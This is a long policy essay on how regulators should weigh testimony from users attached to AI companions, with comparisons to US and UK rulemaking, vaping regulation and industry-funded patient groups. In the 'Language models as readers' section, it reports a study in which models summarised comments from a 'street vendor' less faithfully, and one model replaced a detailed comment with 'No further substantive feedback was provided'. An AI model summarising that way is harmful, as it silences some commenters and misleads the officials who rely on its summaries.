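### What the Chinese users proposed

The Chinese users whom Yuan and colleagues studied mostly did not ask to be left alone. They objected that the platforms' closures treated adults like children and casual users like people with a companion of three years' standing. Some said that people turn to AI because they have no other support, so that removing it leaves them with even less. What they proposed instead included:

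- stronger protection for minors, with adults free to choose what kind of relationship to have
- time reminders, and limits on particular functions in place of whole closures
- clearer reasons when a platform restricts an account, and a way to appeal
- longer notice, complete export of their data, and help with moving to another service
- read-only access, so that people could reread old conversations after a companion closed

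One user would also have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if established relationships could continue. Regulators can learn from such offers what users would give up to keep those relationships, which they can't learn from a letter that reads only "keep it."

The Measures already covered several of these points, including minors, reminders, copies of chat histories, notice and appeals, so the complaint was largely about how platforms had carried out the rules. One user reported that Doubao offered no way to export conversations. If that is right, it may be a breach, which the regulator can investigate without taking a view on love between people and machines.

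Attached users' experience supports some of the proposals better than others. They are good witnesses on whether two weeks is long enough to save three years of conversations. Even read-only access might prolong the trouble for someone like Chen, whose AI character kept her tied to a former boyfriend. On the question of adult choice, attached users have opinions like any other citizen.

### Knowing how it feels and knowing why

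Critics of this approach say that lived experience gives people authority about how something feels, but not about its cause or its effect on others. A woman who now sleeps through the night, for example, cannot be sure the chatbot is the reason, and she may not know that her husband feels shut out.

The objection is mostly right about causes, but attached users sometimes live through something close to an experiment. In August 2025 OpenAI took GPT-4o away from most users and gave it back within days. A writer who worked well with it, badly without it, and well again when it returned has better evidence of its effect than someone who improved once. But she knew which model she had, so her expectations may have caused the changes.

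The September switching was different because users could notice a change before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes it close to a blind test. OpenAI should be able to check its own records to see which complaints of a mid-conversation change followed a real switch and which did not. That would give a likelihood ratio for this kind of testimony, measured on real users. Without that check, officials know that some users were right, but not how many complaints were false alarms.

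The reply is weaker for effects on other people. The movement says that 75% of users report more connection with people in their lives because of GPT-4o. Those people are witnesses too, and they might disagree. A consultation that hears from attached users about their marriages should also try to hear from their spouses.

### Spokespeople and quieter members

A community's spokespeople may not share the experience of its quieter members. AIDS activism had this problem from the start. The activists who mastered the science were mostly educated white men. Some members of the Women's Caucus wanted a six-month halt to private meetings with officials. When regulators held a hearing on fast approval in 1994, activists from the Midwest and the South said that neither the New York nor the San Francisco groups spoke for them.

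The same splits have appeared among AI users. Some Doubao users urged each other to leave bad reviews for Maoxiang, another app from the same company, to put pressure on the firm. Maoxiang's users, who had their own companions to lose, asked them to stop. Others had had enough. One wrote on RedNote about saying goodbye and relying on themselves from now on, and commenters urged continued advocacy. A regulator who consults the campaigners will hear from people like those commenters, not from the person who was saying goodbye. Yuan and colleagues warn that people who never posted may differ from those who did in how distressed they were and whether they wanted to fight.

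An unrepresentative witness can still establish a fact, such as that a company has closed its refund channel. Unrepresentativeness is a much stronger objection to claims about what users want or how most of them fared, and more testimony from the same spokespeople will not help with those. Officials have to find other users, for instance by writing to a random sample of people whose accounts have closed, or through lived-experience panels (standing groups that a regulator recruits for advice).

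Looking beyond the usual spokespeople can also turn up facts they have no way of knowing. Jonathan Wadleigh joined ACT UP in Boston, where he was often the only straight person in the room and the only one with haemophilia. AIDS trials routinely turned away anyone with raised liver enzymes, which people with haemophilia often have, so Wadleigh campaigned to change the rule.

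## The case for judging arguments, not the people who make them

A third view is that officials should start with the reasons a writer gives, instead of discounting attached users or giving them extra weight because of who they are. The objection that a compulsory reminder could interrupt someone during a panic attack is equally good whether it comes from a devoted user, a psychiatrist or a company lobbyist. On this view, officials don't need to know whether the writer loves her chatbot, and ten thousand copies of the objection count no more than one. American and British law already come close to treating consultation replies this way.

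### What officials must do with a comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency making a rule publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone interested, and issues a final rule with a short statement of its reasons. The Act tells agencies to consider the comments but does not expressly tell them to reply, a duty that judges added later. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts first treated a failure to answer important objections as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further, making it a procedural requirement that an agency "consider and respond to significant comments".

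A federal appeals court explained in 1977 that a comment is significant only if it raises a point that, if true, is relevant to the decision and, if the agency accepted it, would require a change to the proposal. Agencies need not answer pure speculation or claims with no stated basis. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) quotes a later ruling in which the same court denied that a majority of commenters can "prevail by sheer weight of numbers". Official tips for commenters, available from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, include the advice that "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters". The tips also say that people can base a comment on how a rule will affect them.

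Suppose the woman who wrote about her sleep had sent her letter to a federal agency that was proposing to ban companion chatbots. The agency could note "I want to keep it" without responding further, and "I will relapse" is close to speculation if she gives no reason. But if she had added that a ban should come with a transition period because her therapist had a four-month waiting list, the agency would probably have to explain why it refused one, however attached she was to the chatbot.

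But she wrote to a state legislator, who owes her no such explanation, because the Act binds federal agencies and not legislatures. Federal agencies can also skip the process for "good cause", which courts have read to mean something close to an emergency, and for certain subjects such as grants and benefits. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) argues that the administration has stretched these exceptions. It cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 went through no notice and comment. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services also dropped a 1971 policy of inviting comments on grants and benefits when the Act did not require it.

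British courts hold public consultations to four requirements, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about a London council's plans to close schools. A public body that consults must do so while it can still change its plans, give people enough information to reply intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their replies into account before it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, in a case about council tax support in Haringey.

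Conscientious consideration requires the decision-maker to understand the substance of the replies and be open to changing the plan, though she may still reject every reply. British law has no general equivalent of the American duty to answer each significant point in writing, so people who suspect that officials ignored them have less evidence of it. In the Haringey case, Lord Wilson added that fairness tends to require more when an authority is considering taking away something people already have. By that reasoning, users who would lose a companion have a stronger claim to a careful consultation than people who might have liked to try one, but this does not give their replies extra weight as evidence.

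### Whether agencies should count what people want

The law is less clear about comments that express only a preference. Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that agencies are wrong to dismiss them. Agencies must decide questions of value that scientific expertise cannot settle, such as how much risk is tolerable for the sake of convenience. The Act lets people submit "views" as well as data and arguments, yet agencies mostly answer the technical comments. In 2002 the National Park Service proposed to allow jet skis in two parts of a protected seashore on the Maryland and Virginia coast. Of 7,600 comments, 7,264 favoured a complete ban there and about 170 supported the proposal. In its final rule the Service discussed safety and crowding but did not address how many commenters wanted a complete ban.

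Mendelson suggests that agencies pay special attention when comments are numerous, lean strongly one way, bear on something the agency may legally consider, are coherent and persuasive, and conflict with the agency's plan. Under her proposal, the agency would then investigate, perhaps with a poll or focus groups, rather than count the comments as votes.

Her best example is a 1997 rule on switches that let drivers turn off their airbags. About 600 members of the public wrote in, almost all wanting a switch for anyone who asked, many because of frightening news reports. The agency thought the commenters had misjudged the risk. It held focus groups, which showed that better information would help, and then sharply restricted the switches and ran a public information campaign. The comments were useful as evidence that people misunderstood airbags, even though they were poor evidence about the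 airbags themselves.

Cynthia Farina and her colleagues at Cornell, who ran an experimental website for public comments, disagree. Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2013), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, divide preferences into four types:

- **Spontaneous** preferences are top-of-the-head reactions. In one survey, 81% of people knew little or nothing about the new US health insurance exchanges, yet well over half reported little or no confidence that the government could run them.
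- **Group-framed** preferences rest on what a group the person identifies with has told them.
- **Informed** preferences follow real attention to accurate facts and to the arguments on both sides.
- **Adaptive** preferences are informed ones that a person has adjusted to what is workable. This is nearly the opposite of Elster's use of the word.

An election gives all four kinds of preference equal weight, but Farina and colleagues argue that rulemaking should not, because agencies have to give reasons for their decisions. Most mass comments come from campaigns by advocacy groups, and so express group-framed preferences. The campaigns select facts to persuade, and their supporters are not a representative sample. Some people also write many times. In two large campaigns, over mercury and polar bears, more than half of the emails came from people who had each sent at least two, and in some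 cases more than 300. People's views can also change when they learn more. In one experiment, a majority of participants wanted to cut US foreign aid. Once they learned what share of the budget it took, a majority wanted to raise it.

Mendelson (2013), in *Should Mass Comments Count?*, replied that preferences in comments can still be relevant and are typically far more specific than anything an agency could learn from an election. Garbow and McDermott (2014), two lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency, agreed more bluntly in *Comments on "Rulemaking vs. Democracy"*, answering "All of it" when asked what kind of participation agencies should value.

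The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither wants officials to follow the majority of comments. Farina and colleagues are right that large numbers of form letters cannot show what the public would think after hearing both sides. That is a reason not to obey the letters, but Mendelson asks only that large numbers of them prompt an agency to find out more. The airbag agency did that without accepting the commenters' view.

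### Applying the dispute to attached users

Attached users are unusual among mass commenters because they know the product well. Few of the people who emailed the government about polar bears had encountered one, whereas an attached user may have spent a thousand hours with her chatbot. Her wish to keep it is therefore better informed than a spontaneous preference. But Farina and colleagues also ask whether a person has considered the opposing case, and a signature on a petition to save GPT-4o doesn't show that. An official who had only the signatures would have to treat them as group-framed preferences.

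The Chinese users who offered to accept time reminders or identity checks had thought about why the state wanted a rule. Farina and colleagues would classify their offers as adaptive preferences, which deserve weight in rulemaking. Attached users who want to influence a rule would therefore do better to describe an acceptable compromise than to collect more signatures.

Under Mendelson's approach, the signatures matter only if they bear on something the agency has power over. The number of people who miss GPT-4o is little evidence for the #Keep4o protesters' complaint that OpenAI deceived them. The same number would matter more to an agency deciding how much notice companies must give before retiring a model, because it suggests how many people short notice would hurt.

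Both sides agree that reports of experience are valuable. Farina and colleagues call the useful kind "situated knowledge", meaning what a person knows about a rule's likely effects from living in the situation it would change. When the Department of Transportation proposed electronic monitoring of truck drivers' hours, drivers who already used such systems described running out of legal driving time because of traffic and having to stop close to home or somewhere unsafe. Others explained that dispatchers used the data to push them to drive every permitted hour, which disrupted their sleep. An attached user could similarly describe what happened when a two-hour reminder appeared during a conversation about suicide.

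Farina and colleagues write that none of their examples was likely to change an agency's thinking radically, though each could help it see how a rule would work in practice. They recommend asking, before a consultation opens, whether the people it would reach have relevant knowledge. Women of childbearing age, for example, have a large stake in limits on mercury pollution, but their experience would probably not help an agency set the limit. Similarly, attached users' experience would probably not help a regulator estimate what proportion of teenagers an AI companion harms.

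People with situated knowledge usually present it as a story, which officials may not recognise as evidence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's study of three US rules, which Mendelson describes, found that agencies gave most attention to comments that showed legal and technical sophistication. Organised groups wrote far more of those, and the comments often left out concerns that ordinary people had raised. Cuéllar found that sophistication was a better predictor of whether an agency adopted a suggestion than the writer's identity was. A second study, of 40 rules, found that agencies favoured business even after the researchers allowed for the quality of the comments, though they measured quality by rough signs such as length and attachments. If Cuéllar is right, officials do mostly judge the comment and not the person. That still puts a grieving user without a lawyer at a disadvantage, because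 officials partly judge a comment by its legal and technical sophistication.

### Language models as readers

An official cannot read a hundred thousand comments, so agencies use software. The US Department of Justice's Docketscope tool uses AI to find duplicate and computer-generated comments, group the rest by topic, and pick out the arguments the agency has to consider. The Department of the Interior has a similar Public Comment Analysis Tool, and the Department of Energy's PermitAI extracts information from comments on environmental reviews. In Britain, a government team built Consult, which sorts replies into themes. Its first live trial, in 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures.

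In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models ignore who wrote a public comment when they summarize it. They took 182 real comments on two US environmental proposals, removed any clues to the writers' identities, and added an opening line and signature from an invented author. They used 16 names suggesting different races and genders, and presented each as both a financial analyst and a street vendor, for a total of 32 identities. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta wrote more than 106,000 summaries, which the researchers compared with the original comments using automated measures.

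Gender made no difference, and the effects of race depended on which names the researchers had used. Occupation did have a consistent effect. All eight models preserved less of the meaning when the writer was a street vendor. The average gap was small. Summaries of the street vendor's writing were about 1% less similar to the original and read about 0.7 school grades simpler. The similarity gap ranged from about 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's, so an agency's choice of model affects the size of the gap. Deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes had almost no effect, which is reassuring for people who write in a hurry or in distress.

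Part of the gap may come from the measures. The reading-level formula counts syllables, and "financial analyst" has six, against three for "street vendor". In a fifty-word summary, one mention of the writer's job would produce a difference of 0.7 grades. A summary that mentioned street vending might also score as less similar to a comment about air pollution. These effects could not explain the worst cases, though. One model summarised a comment in detail when it had no author, but when the author was a street vendor it wrote only, "No further substantive feedback was provided." An official who relied on that summary would not have learned the commenter's arguments.

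An agency could use Kim and colleagues' method to test whether models treat attached users differently, which their study did not do. It could take a set of objections to a draft chatbot rule, add "I talk to my AI companion every evening" to one copy of each, and compare the model's summaries of the two versions. If an objection is about the rule's wording, the summaries should be the same. If the comment reports an experience, the added sentence is part of the evidence, and the summary should include it.

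Removing identities before the model reads the comments would take a lot of work. When Kim and colleagues tried to automate it, the software made so many mistakes that they had to check every comment by hand. They also had to rephrase passages where the writer's identity was part of the argument. Merging duplicates automatically raises a related problem. Kim and colleagues set aside 6,923 of the 9,438 comments they collected as near-copies. Little is lost if the copies all make the same argument, but if they are reports of losing a companion, each may come from a different person who lost one. An agency that merges them should at least record how many people sent each version.

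### Evidence that rests on someone's word

Under the 1977 test, an agency considers whether a comment would matter "if true". It can therefore decide which comments to answer before it decides whom to believe, but it eventually has to decide both. An official can assess the objection about panic attacks by thinking through how the reminder would work, but to find out whether the woman who wrote the letter now sleeps through the night, the official has to take her word for it or look for records.

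The value of a user's testimony depends on her position and her honesty. If a regulator who ignored writers' identities deleted "I have talked to my companion most evenings for a year" from a letter, the rest would be nearly worthless, because the regulator could not tell whether the writer had ever used a chatbot or was a real person. The regulator would also lose reasons both to trust and to doubt the letter, since that sentence reveals the writer's experience and her attachment.

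Mendelson accepts this point, although she defends comments that express only a preference. In *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), she writes that it surely matters whether someone commenting on a disability rule uses a prosthetic leg. In her earlier article, she proposed that agencies give less weight to anonymous comments, especially those claiming personal experience, and ask commenters to affirm that nobody is paying them. An agency could still remove a commenter's name from the published version on request. That would suit attached users, who may want officials to know who they are but have good reason to fear mockery if strangers do.

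Without knowing who wrote a comment, an official can judge well its objections to a rule's wording, its proposed compromises, and any facts that anyone can look up. But to judge the woman's account of her sleep, the official needs to know how long she has used the chatbot, whether she still does, and whether anyone asked or paid her to write.

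## What vapers' testimony got right and wrong

Officials seldom find out whether the testimony they receive is right. Vaping is a useful test because thousands of former smokers told officials what vapes had done for them before researchers had run many trials. A vape, or e-cigarette, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine into a vapour, without burning tobacco. Vapers are an imperfect match for people who love a chatbot because their attachment is partly chemical. But they knew the product from daily use, many felt they owed it their health, and companies stood to profit if officials believed them.

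### How vapers lobbied Brussels and Washington

In December 2012 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed that all but the weakest vapes should need a medicines licence, as nicotine patches do. Vapers replied that vaping had got them off cigarettes, that flavours had helped, and that a licensing system designed for drug companies would take products that worked off the market. Some politicians campaigned alongside them. Taylor, a British member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Can you help me campaign against ecigs being regulated as medicines* that such rules would raise costs and limit choice, and that smokers enjoy vapes in a way they don't enjoy gum or patches.

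On 8 October 2013 the Parliament rejected compulsory medicines licensing. Gamucci, a vape company, thanked members for considering the views of "many thousands of electronic cigarette smokers", according to Tobacco Reporter's *European Parliament gives vote of confidence to electronic cigarettes*. Martin McKee, a professor of public health, blamed intensive lobbying, and Glantz (2013) quoted him with approval in *Amendments to EU Tobacco Product Directive ignores scientific evidence*. Companies lobbied hard on the directive. McKee (2013) put Philip Morris's spending at up to €1.25 million in 2012, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Tobacco lobbyists all fired up ahead of key vote* (2013) reported that nearly 40 industry organisations had contacted a single member within six months. Vapers and vape companies wanted the same result, so we can't tell from the vote which of them persuaded the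 Parliament.

The final law, adopted in April 2014, kept vapes on sale as consumer goods. It capped nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre and tanks at 2 millilitres, and left flavours to national governments. During the negotiations, campaigners had written to every member that the proposals would ban the vapes then on sale, according to EU Reporter's *Tobacco Products Directive & electronic cigarettes*. The limits did remove stronger liquids and larger tanks, but vaping kept growing. ASH, a British anti-smoking charity, estimated that Great Britain had 2.9 million adult vapers in 2017, when the rules took full effect, and 3.6 million in 2019.

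In May 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its authority over cigarettes to vapes. Its rule required makers of any vape launched after 15 February 2007, which covered nearly all vapes, to show that selling it was appropriate for protecting public health. The agency had received more than 135,000 comments on its 2014 draft, and CASAA, a vapers' group, had urged its members to send their stories of quitting smoking. The FDA accepted that some smokers might switch to vapes, but thought there was too little evidence to exempt vapes from the rule. It let makers keep selling while they prepared applications, and postponed the deadline until a court made it set one in 2020.

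### Whether vaping helped people quit

When the European Parliament voted, the best trial was a month old and inconclusive. Bullen and colleagues (2013), in *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, randomly assigned 657 smokers in New Zealand to nicotine vapes, patches or nicotine-free vapes. After six months, 7.3% of those given nicotine vapes had stopped smoking, compared with 5.8% of those given patches and 4.1% of those given nicotine-free vapes. Differences that small could easily have arisen by chance.

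*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) changed many minds. Hajek and colleagues recruited 886 smokers at English stop-smoking services. They gave one half of the smokers a refillable vape and the other half their choice of nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum. Both groups also had weekly counselling. After a year, 18.0% of the vape group had stopped smoking, confirmed by a breath test for carbon monoxide, compared with 9.9% of the other group.

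Later trials also found that vapes help people quit smoking. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review in August 2026 to cover 80 studies and 29,861 adults. According to Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, of every 100 smokers who use nicotine vapes to quit, 8 to 10 stop for at least six months, compared with 6 using nicotine replacement. Cochrane is confident in that comparison, which is based on 11 studies. About 5 in 100 succeed with counselling alone or no help, but this comparison is less certain because participants knew what they were getting.

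The vapers were right that vaping helps people quit smoking, and they said so years before trials confirmed it. An official who had dismissed their letters as the wishes of addicts would have made a serious mistake.

But many of the same vapers were probably wrong about why they themselves quit. Suppose 100 smokers try vapes, nine quit, and all nine write letters crediting vaping. If five would have quit anyway, only four of the letters are correct, assuming that vapes did not keep anyone smoking who would otherwise have stopped. Nobody can tell from the letters which four those are. The group can still be right about the product even though most of its members misjudge their own cases.

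Vapers who said "I quit" also usually meant they had quit cigarettes, not nicotine. In the trial by Hajek and colleagues, 80% of the successful quitters in the vape group were still vaping a year later. Across the trials that Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) summarised, 54% of people who used vapes to quit were still using them at six months.

Researchers have sometimes been too dismissive of vapers. *Perceptions of a prescription model for accessing nicotine vaping products* (2023) analysed 1,405 submissions from vapers to Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, on its proposal to require prescriptions. Some 84% warned of bad consequences such as a return to smoking, and 55% cited benefits such as easier breathing or help with quitting. The paper concluded that vapers did not appreciate the health risks or the evidence linking vapes to relapse, and recommended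 campaigns to correct these views. It may have been right about some of the risks, but Cochrane had already found strong evidence that vapes help people quit smoking, as vapers had said.

### Flavours and licensing

A former smoker who writes "mango got me off cigarettes" knows that she liked mango, but not whether she would have quit with a tobacco-flavoured vape. *An exploration of flavours in studies of e-cigarettes* (Lindson et al., 2023) pooled the trials that recorded flavours and found no clear link between flavour and quitting success, though it had few data. The claim that people need flavours to quit is therefore unproven.

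The claim that restricting flavours sends some people back to cigarettes has better support. *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman et al., 2023) found in American retail data that cigarette sales rose where states and cities restricted flavoured vapes. Sales figures do not identify the buyers, and they miss illegal vapes and purchases across state lines, but they fit what the vapers predicted.

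The FDA left it to the companies to show that a flavoured vape helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one, by enough to outweigh its appeal to young people. From 2021 it refused applications for more than a million flavoured products. Manufacturers complained that it had changed its requirements partway through, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025. Whether or not the process was fair, the FDA was asking for a comparison that personal stories cannot supply.

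The warning about medicines licensing proved mostly right. Britain made medicines licences for vapes optional. British American Tobacco obtained one in 2015 for a vape called e-Voke but never sold it. Companies sold millions of unlicensed vapes as ordinary consumer goods, and many of the successful trials tested products of this kind.

Australia took the stricter approach in October 2021, when it began requiring a prescription for any nicotine vape. Yet the government's household drug survey found that current vaping rose from 2.5% of people in 2019 to 7.0% in 2022–23, as most vapers bought illegally. Vapers had warned that the rule would drive people back to cigarettes, but daily smoking fell from 11.0% to 8.3% over the same period. That does not refute the warning, because most vapers ignored the rule and so did not lose access to vapes.

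### What vapers could not have known

People who tried vaping but kept smoking had little reason to write to regulators, like people who gave up on a chatbot. In the trial by Hajek and colleagues, 82% of the vape group had not quit smoking after a year. But the personal testimonials that the Scottish Government summarised from its 2022 consultation on vaping came from people who had used vapes to help them give up smoking. An official who estimated the success rate from such testimonials would put it close to 100%.

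The European Commission partly corrected for this in its 2023 consultation on tobacco rules by asking citizens which products they used. According to the Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026), 43% used both traditional tobacco and newer products such as vapes, 29% used only the newer ones, 15% used only traditional tobacco, and 13% used neither. Many of the people defending vapes as a replacement for cigarettes may therefore still have been smoking. The Commission also attributed citizens' dislike of the existing rules to 87% of them being users. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the numbers, but it does not make any particular objection wrong.

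Teenagers who had never smoked were largely missing from the testimony. American vapers who wrote to the FDA in 2014 could describe their own smoking, but they could not foresee Juul, a small, high-nicotine device that became popular in schools. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, current vaping among high-school students rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 27.5% in 2019, then fell to 7.8% in 2024. In Britain in 2025, 1 in 5 children aged 11 to 17 had tried vaping, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and vapes* (2026).

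Whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke is harder to establish, and adult vapers have no special knowledge of it. Begh and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, found that young people who vape are more likely to smoke later. But those teenagers might have smoked anyway, and very weak population-level evidence suggests that smoking may fall as vaping rises. Bates argues the vapers' side in *UK government intensifies anti-vaping, pro-smoking agenda*. He estimates that youth smoking in Great Britain has roughly halved since 2011 and argues that teenagers inclined to use nicotine now vape instead, though he concedes that some of the fall might have happened anyway.

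Nobody in 2013 could testify about the effects of vaping for thirty years either, since vapes had been widely sold for less than ten. The evidence is still incomplete. Cochrane found no sign of serious harm in the short term but calls for longer and larger trials, and the UK government says that data on long-term harm are still emerging. The government also accepts that vaping is less harmful than smoking, so a smoker who switches is probably better off even though the full extent of the harm is unknown, but a teenager who would never have smoked gets no such benefit.

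### Company money in vapers' groups

The World Vapers' Alliance, launched in May 2020, says it "amplifies the voice of passionate vapers around the world". The Consumer Choice Center set up and funds the alliance, and takes tobacco industry money, according to TobaccoTactics' *World Vapers' Alliance*, a page by tobacco-control researchers at the University of Bath. In January 2022, reporters cited internal documents and sources in The Daily Beast's *Guess Who's Secretly Backing This 'Anti-Smoking' Vape Group* to argue that British American Tobacco had itself directed and funded the alliance.

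The alliance's director, Michael Landl, denied that it was a front. In Planet of the Vapes' *WVA Responds To Funding Questions* (2022), he accused journalists of spinning "public information into a conspiracy", which disputes that the funding was secret more than that it existed. Vaping360's *Astroturf Vaping Group Exposed (For the Second Time)* confirms that vaping activists already knew of the tobacco company's involvement. It also says that many of them resent the tobacco industry, and suggests that this is why the alliance had only 20,000 individual members. An official who treated the alliance as the voice of vapers would have misjudged vapers' views as well as the alliance's funding.

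Other cases are less clear. Public Health England, then the government's health agency, paid £40,000 for videos co-produced by the New Nicotine Alliance, a British group that campaigns for alternatives to cigarettes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Public Health England paid group linked to Big Tobacco* (2020) reported that the group had ties to Philip Morris. Some people defend such ties by saying that unpaid consumers rarely have the time or money to organise. An opinion piece, Tobacco Reporter's *The limits of People Power* (2016), argues that industry money does not make a consumer group "less a legitimate voice". A funded vaper may mean what she says, but the funder can choose which vapers get a platform and drop them if their views change.

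Companies can also reach individuals without going through a group. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26% of the 1,405 Australian submissions contained text from an industry-led campaign, and that this let companies submit their arguments without declaring a conflict of interest.

In 2026 Philip Morris used AI for the same purpose when the European Commission invited views on stricter tobacco rules. Posters in tobacco shops carried a code that opened a writing tool, which asked multiple-choice questions and drafted a first-person reply. *Netherlands*, an account by the French anti-tobacco group Génération Sans Tabac, reports that eleven of the twelve concerns users could choose produced arguments against stricter rules, that the drafts included claims users had not selected, and that only six of 370 replies traced to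 the tool favoured stricter regulation.

Dutch journalists ran more than 65,000 replies from fifteen countries through an AI-writing detector, which classified 35% as AI-written (Torbidoni, 2026, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*). Some of these may not have come from Philip Morris's tool, since people also use ordinary chatbots to write letters. The company answered that users could edit every word and decide whether to send the reply. The Dutch advertising watchdog nonetheless ruled against the campaign, partly because Philip Morris owned and paid for the text generator (Dutch News, *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*).

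A reply drafted by software can express a sincere preference, because the user chose to send it. But it is almost useless as testimony about the user's experience, since the software would have written much the same thing whatever had happened to them. This also weakens the evidence from a count by We Are Innovation, a pro-innovation network, which found that over 90% of some 82,000 replies objected to the Commission's approach. According to Magenta (2026), in *Tobacco*, the network's chief executive argued that such consistency across groups points to "a shared problem". That would follow if the writers had reached their views independently.

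### Article 5.3 and the unfunded vaper

Tobacco is unusual in having a treaty on how governments should treat company lobbying. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, governments should deal with the industry only when necessary and do so openly. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so it does not bind the FDA.

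Britain applies the article by asking people to declare their links to the tobacco industry. In 2023 the UK government consulted on youth vaping and on a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials received 118,756 replies and rejected 90,835 as the work of bots, partly because many duplicates arrived quickly from a few internet addresses. Among the remaining 27,921 replies, 307 declared a link. Officials summarised those views but did not consider them when deciding policy.

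The exclusion made little difference to the totals. About 51% of all respondents opposed restricting flavours, compared with 65% of those with tobacco links. If everyone had answered the question, removing the 307 respondents with tobacco links would have lowered the overall figure by about 0.2 percentage points. The exclusion also removed few arguments, because other people had raised the same concerns about quitting. But officials did not ask about links to vaping companies, so the owner of a vape business with no tobacco ties counted as an ordinary respondent.

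Under-18s, the people the flavour rules were meant to protect, made up 248 of the 27,025 individual respondents, or about 1%. Despite the 51% who opposed restrictions, the government sought powers to restrict flavours, citing evidence that fruit and sweet flavours attract children. Many opponents had admitted, against their own interest, that some flavours attract children. More than half of the opponents said the best way to restrict flavours would be to limit how companies describe them. In July 2026 the government proposed restrictions on flavour names, though it can also restrict the flavours themselves.

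Scottish officials have had to decide who counts as linked to the industry. The Scottish Government's 2022 consultation drew 757 replies, of which it recorded 15 as directly linked and 9 as indirectly linked. Its analysts had reclassified three individuals who had declared a link, typically because their only explanation was that they vaped. In 2024 it counted any shop that sells tobacco as indirectly linked, according to its *Draft Environmental Protection (Single-use Vapes) (Scotland) Regulations 2024*. SLR's *Views of convenience retailers 'omitted' from vaping and tobacco consultation* reported that the Scottish Grocers' Federation had already objected to the exclusion of shopkeepers from the UK-wide consultation. Shopkeepers have money at stake, but they also know how people buy illegal vapes, and officials can check much of what they say about it.

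The analysts were right about the three vapers. Article 5.3 covers the interests of the tobacco industry, and a person who enjoys vaping is not part of that industry merely because she wants the same rule as a company. The guidelines justify the article by citing an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. A former smoker who wants to stay off cigarettes shares the main aim of public health, even if she is wrong about mango flavor. If officials had excluded everyone who vaped, they would have lost accurate testimony about quitting.

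The best argument for extending the rule is that companies can speak through people they do not pay. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the Commission to run background checks on people who reply to its consultations. Such checks make sense for supposed experts and organisations, but a check on a private citizen would find little and might discourage her from writing. A better approach would be to ask every respondent whether anyone paid her or supplied her text, and to treat borrowed wording as the company's. Officials could still read whatever she added about her own life.

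### Why chatbots are a harder case

Vapers could compare their product with a far more harmful one. Smoking kills up to two-thirds of long-term smokers, so a vape could carry real risks and still greatly benefit a smoker who switched. An official could accept that a vaper was addicted and that her preference served a company, and still conclude that she should keep her vape.

The alternative to a companion chatbot varies much more than the alternative to vaping. One woman might otherwise spend her evenings drinking, which makes the comparison with vaping close, but another might otherwise ring her sister. An official can learn little about whether the second woman is better off from her saying "I want to keep it", and she may not know what she would be doing without it. Letters would be more useful if writers described how they spent their evenings before the chatbot and during any period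 without it.

Quitting smoking is also easier to verify than feeling less lonely. Hajek and colleagues could check smokers' claims with a breath test, but researchers who study loneliness usually have to ask people how they feel. Someone who loves her chatbot may give a hopeful answer in a trial for the same reason she would in a letter to a regulator.

Finally, no treaty tells governments to keep AI companies at arm's length, and the reasoning behind Article 5.3 would not easily apply to them. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, which is why the guidelines can call the conflict between the tobacco industry's interests and public health irreconcilable. A chatbot company might profit from a product that is good for most of its users. Officials therefore have a weaker reason to disregard an AI company's views altogether, but just as much reason to ask whether it wrote its users' letters.

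## Patient groups and company money

A company can influence which customers officials hear from by finding people who already like its product, paying for their flights and helping them organise. Everything those people tell officials may still be sincere. Drug companies have long supported patient groups, the charities that represent people with a particular disease. Some regulators and charities publish who paid whom, so researchers can compare what people say with and without company funding.

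### How much the groups receive

*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 US patient groups with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. At least 86 of them (83%) took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Of the other 18, 13 published nothing about their donors, and only one of the 104 stated that it refused industry money. At least 39% of the groups had current or former industry executives on their boards. McCoy told reporters that the patient voice was speaking "with a pharma accent", according to KFF Health News' *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*.

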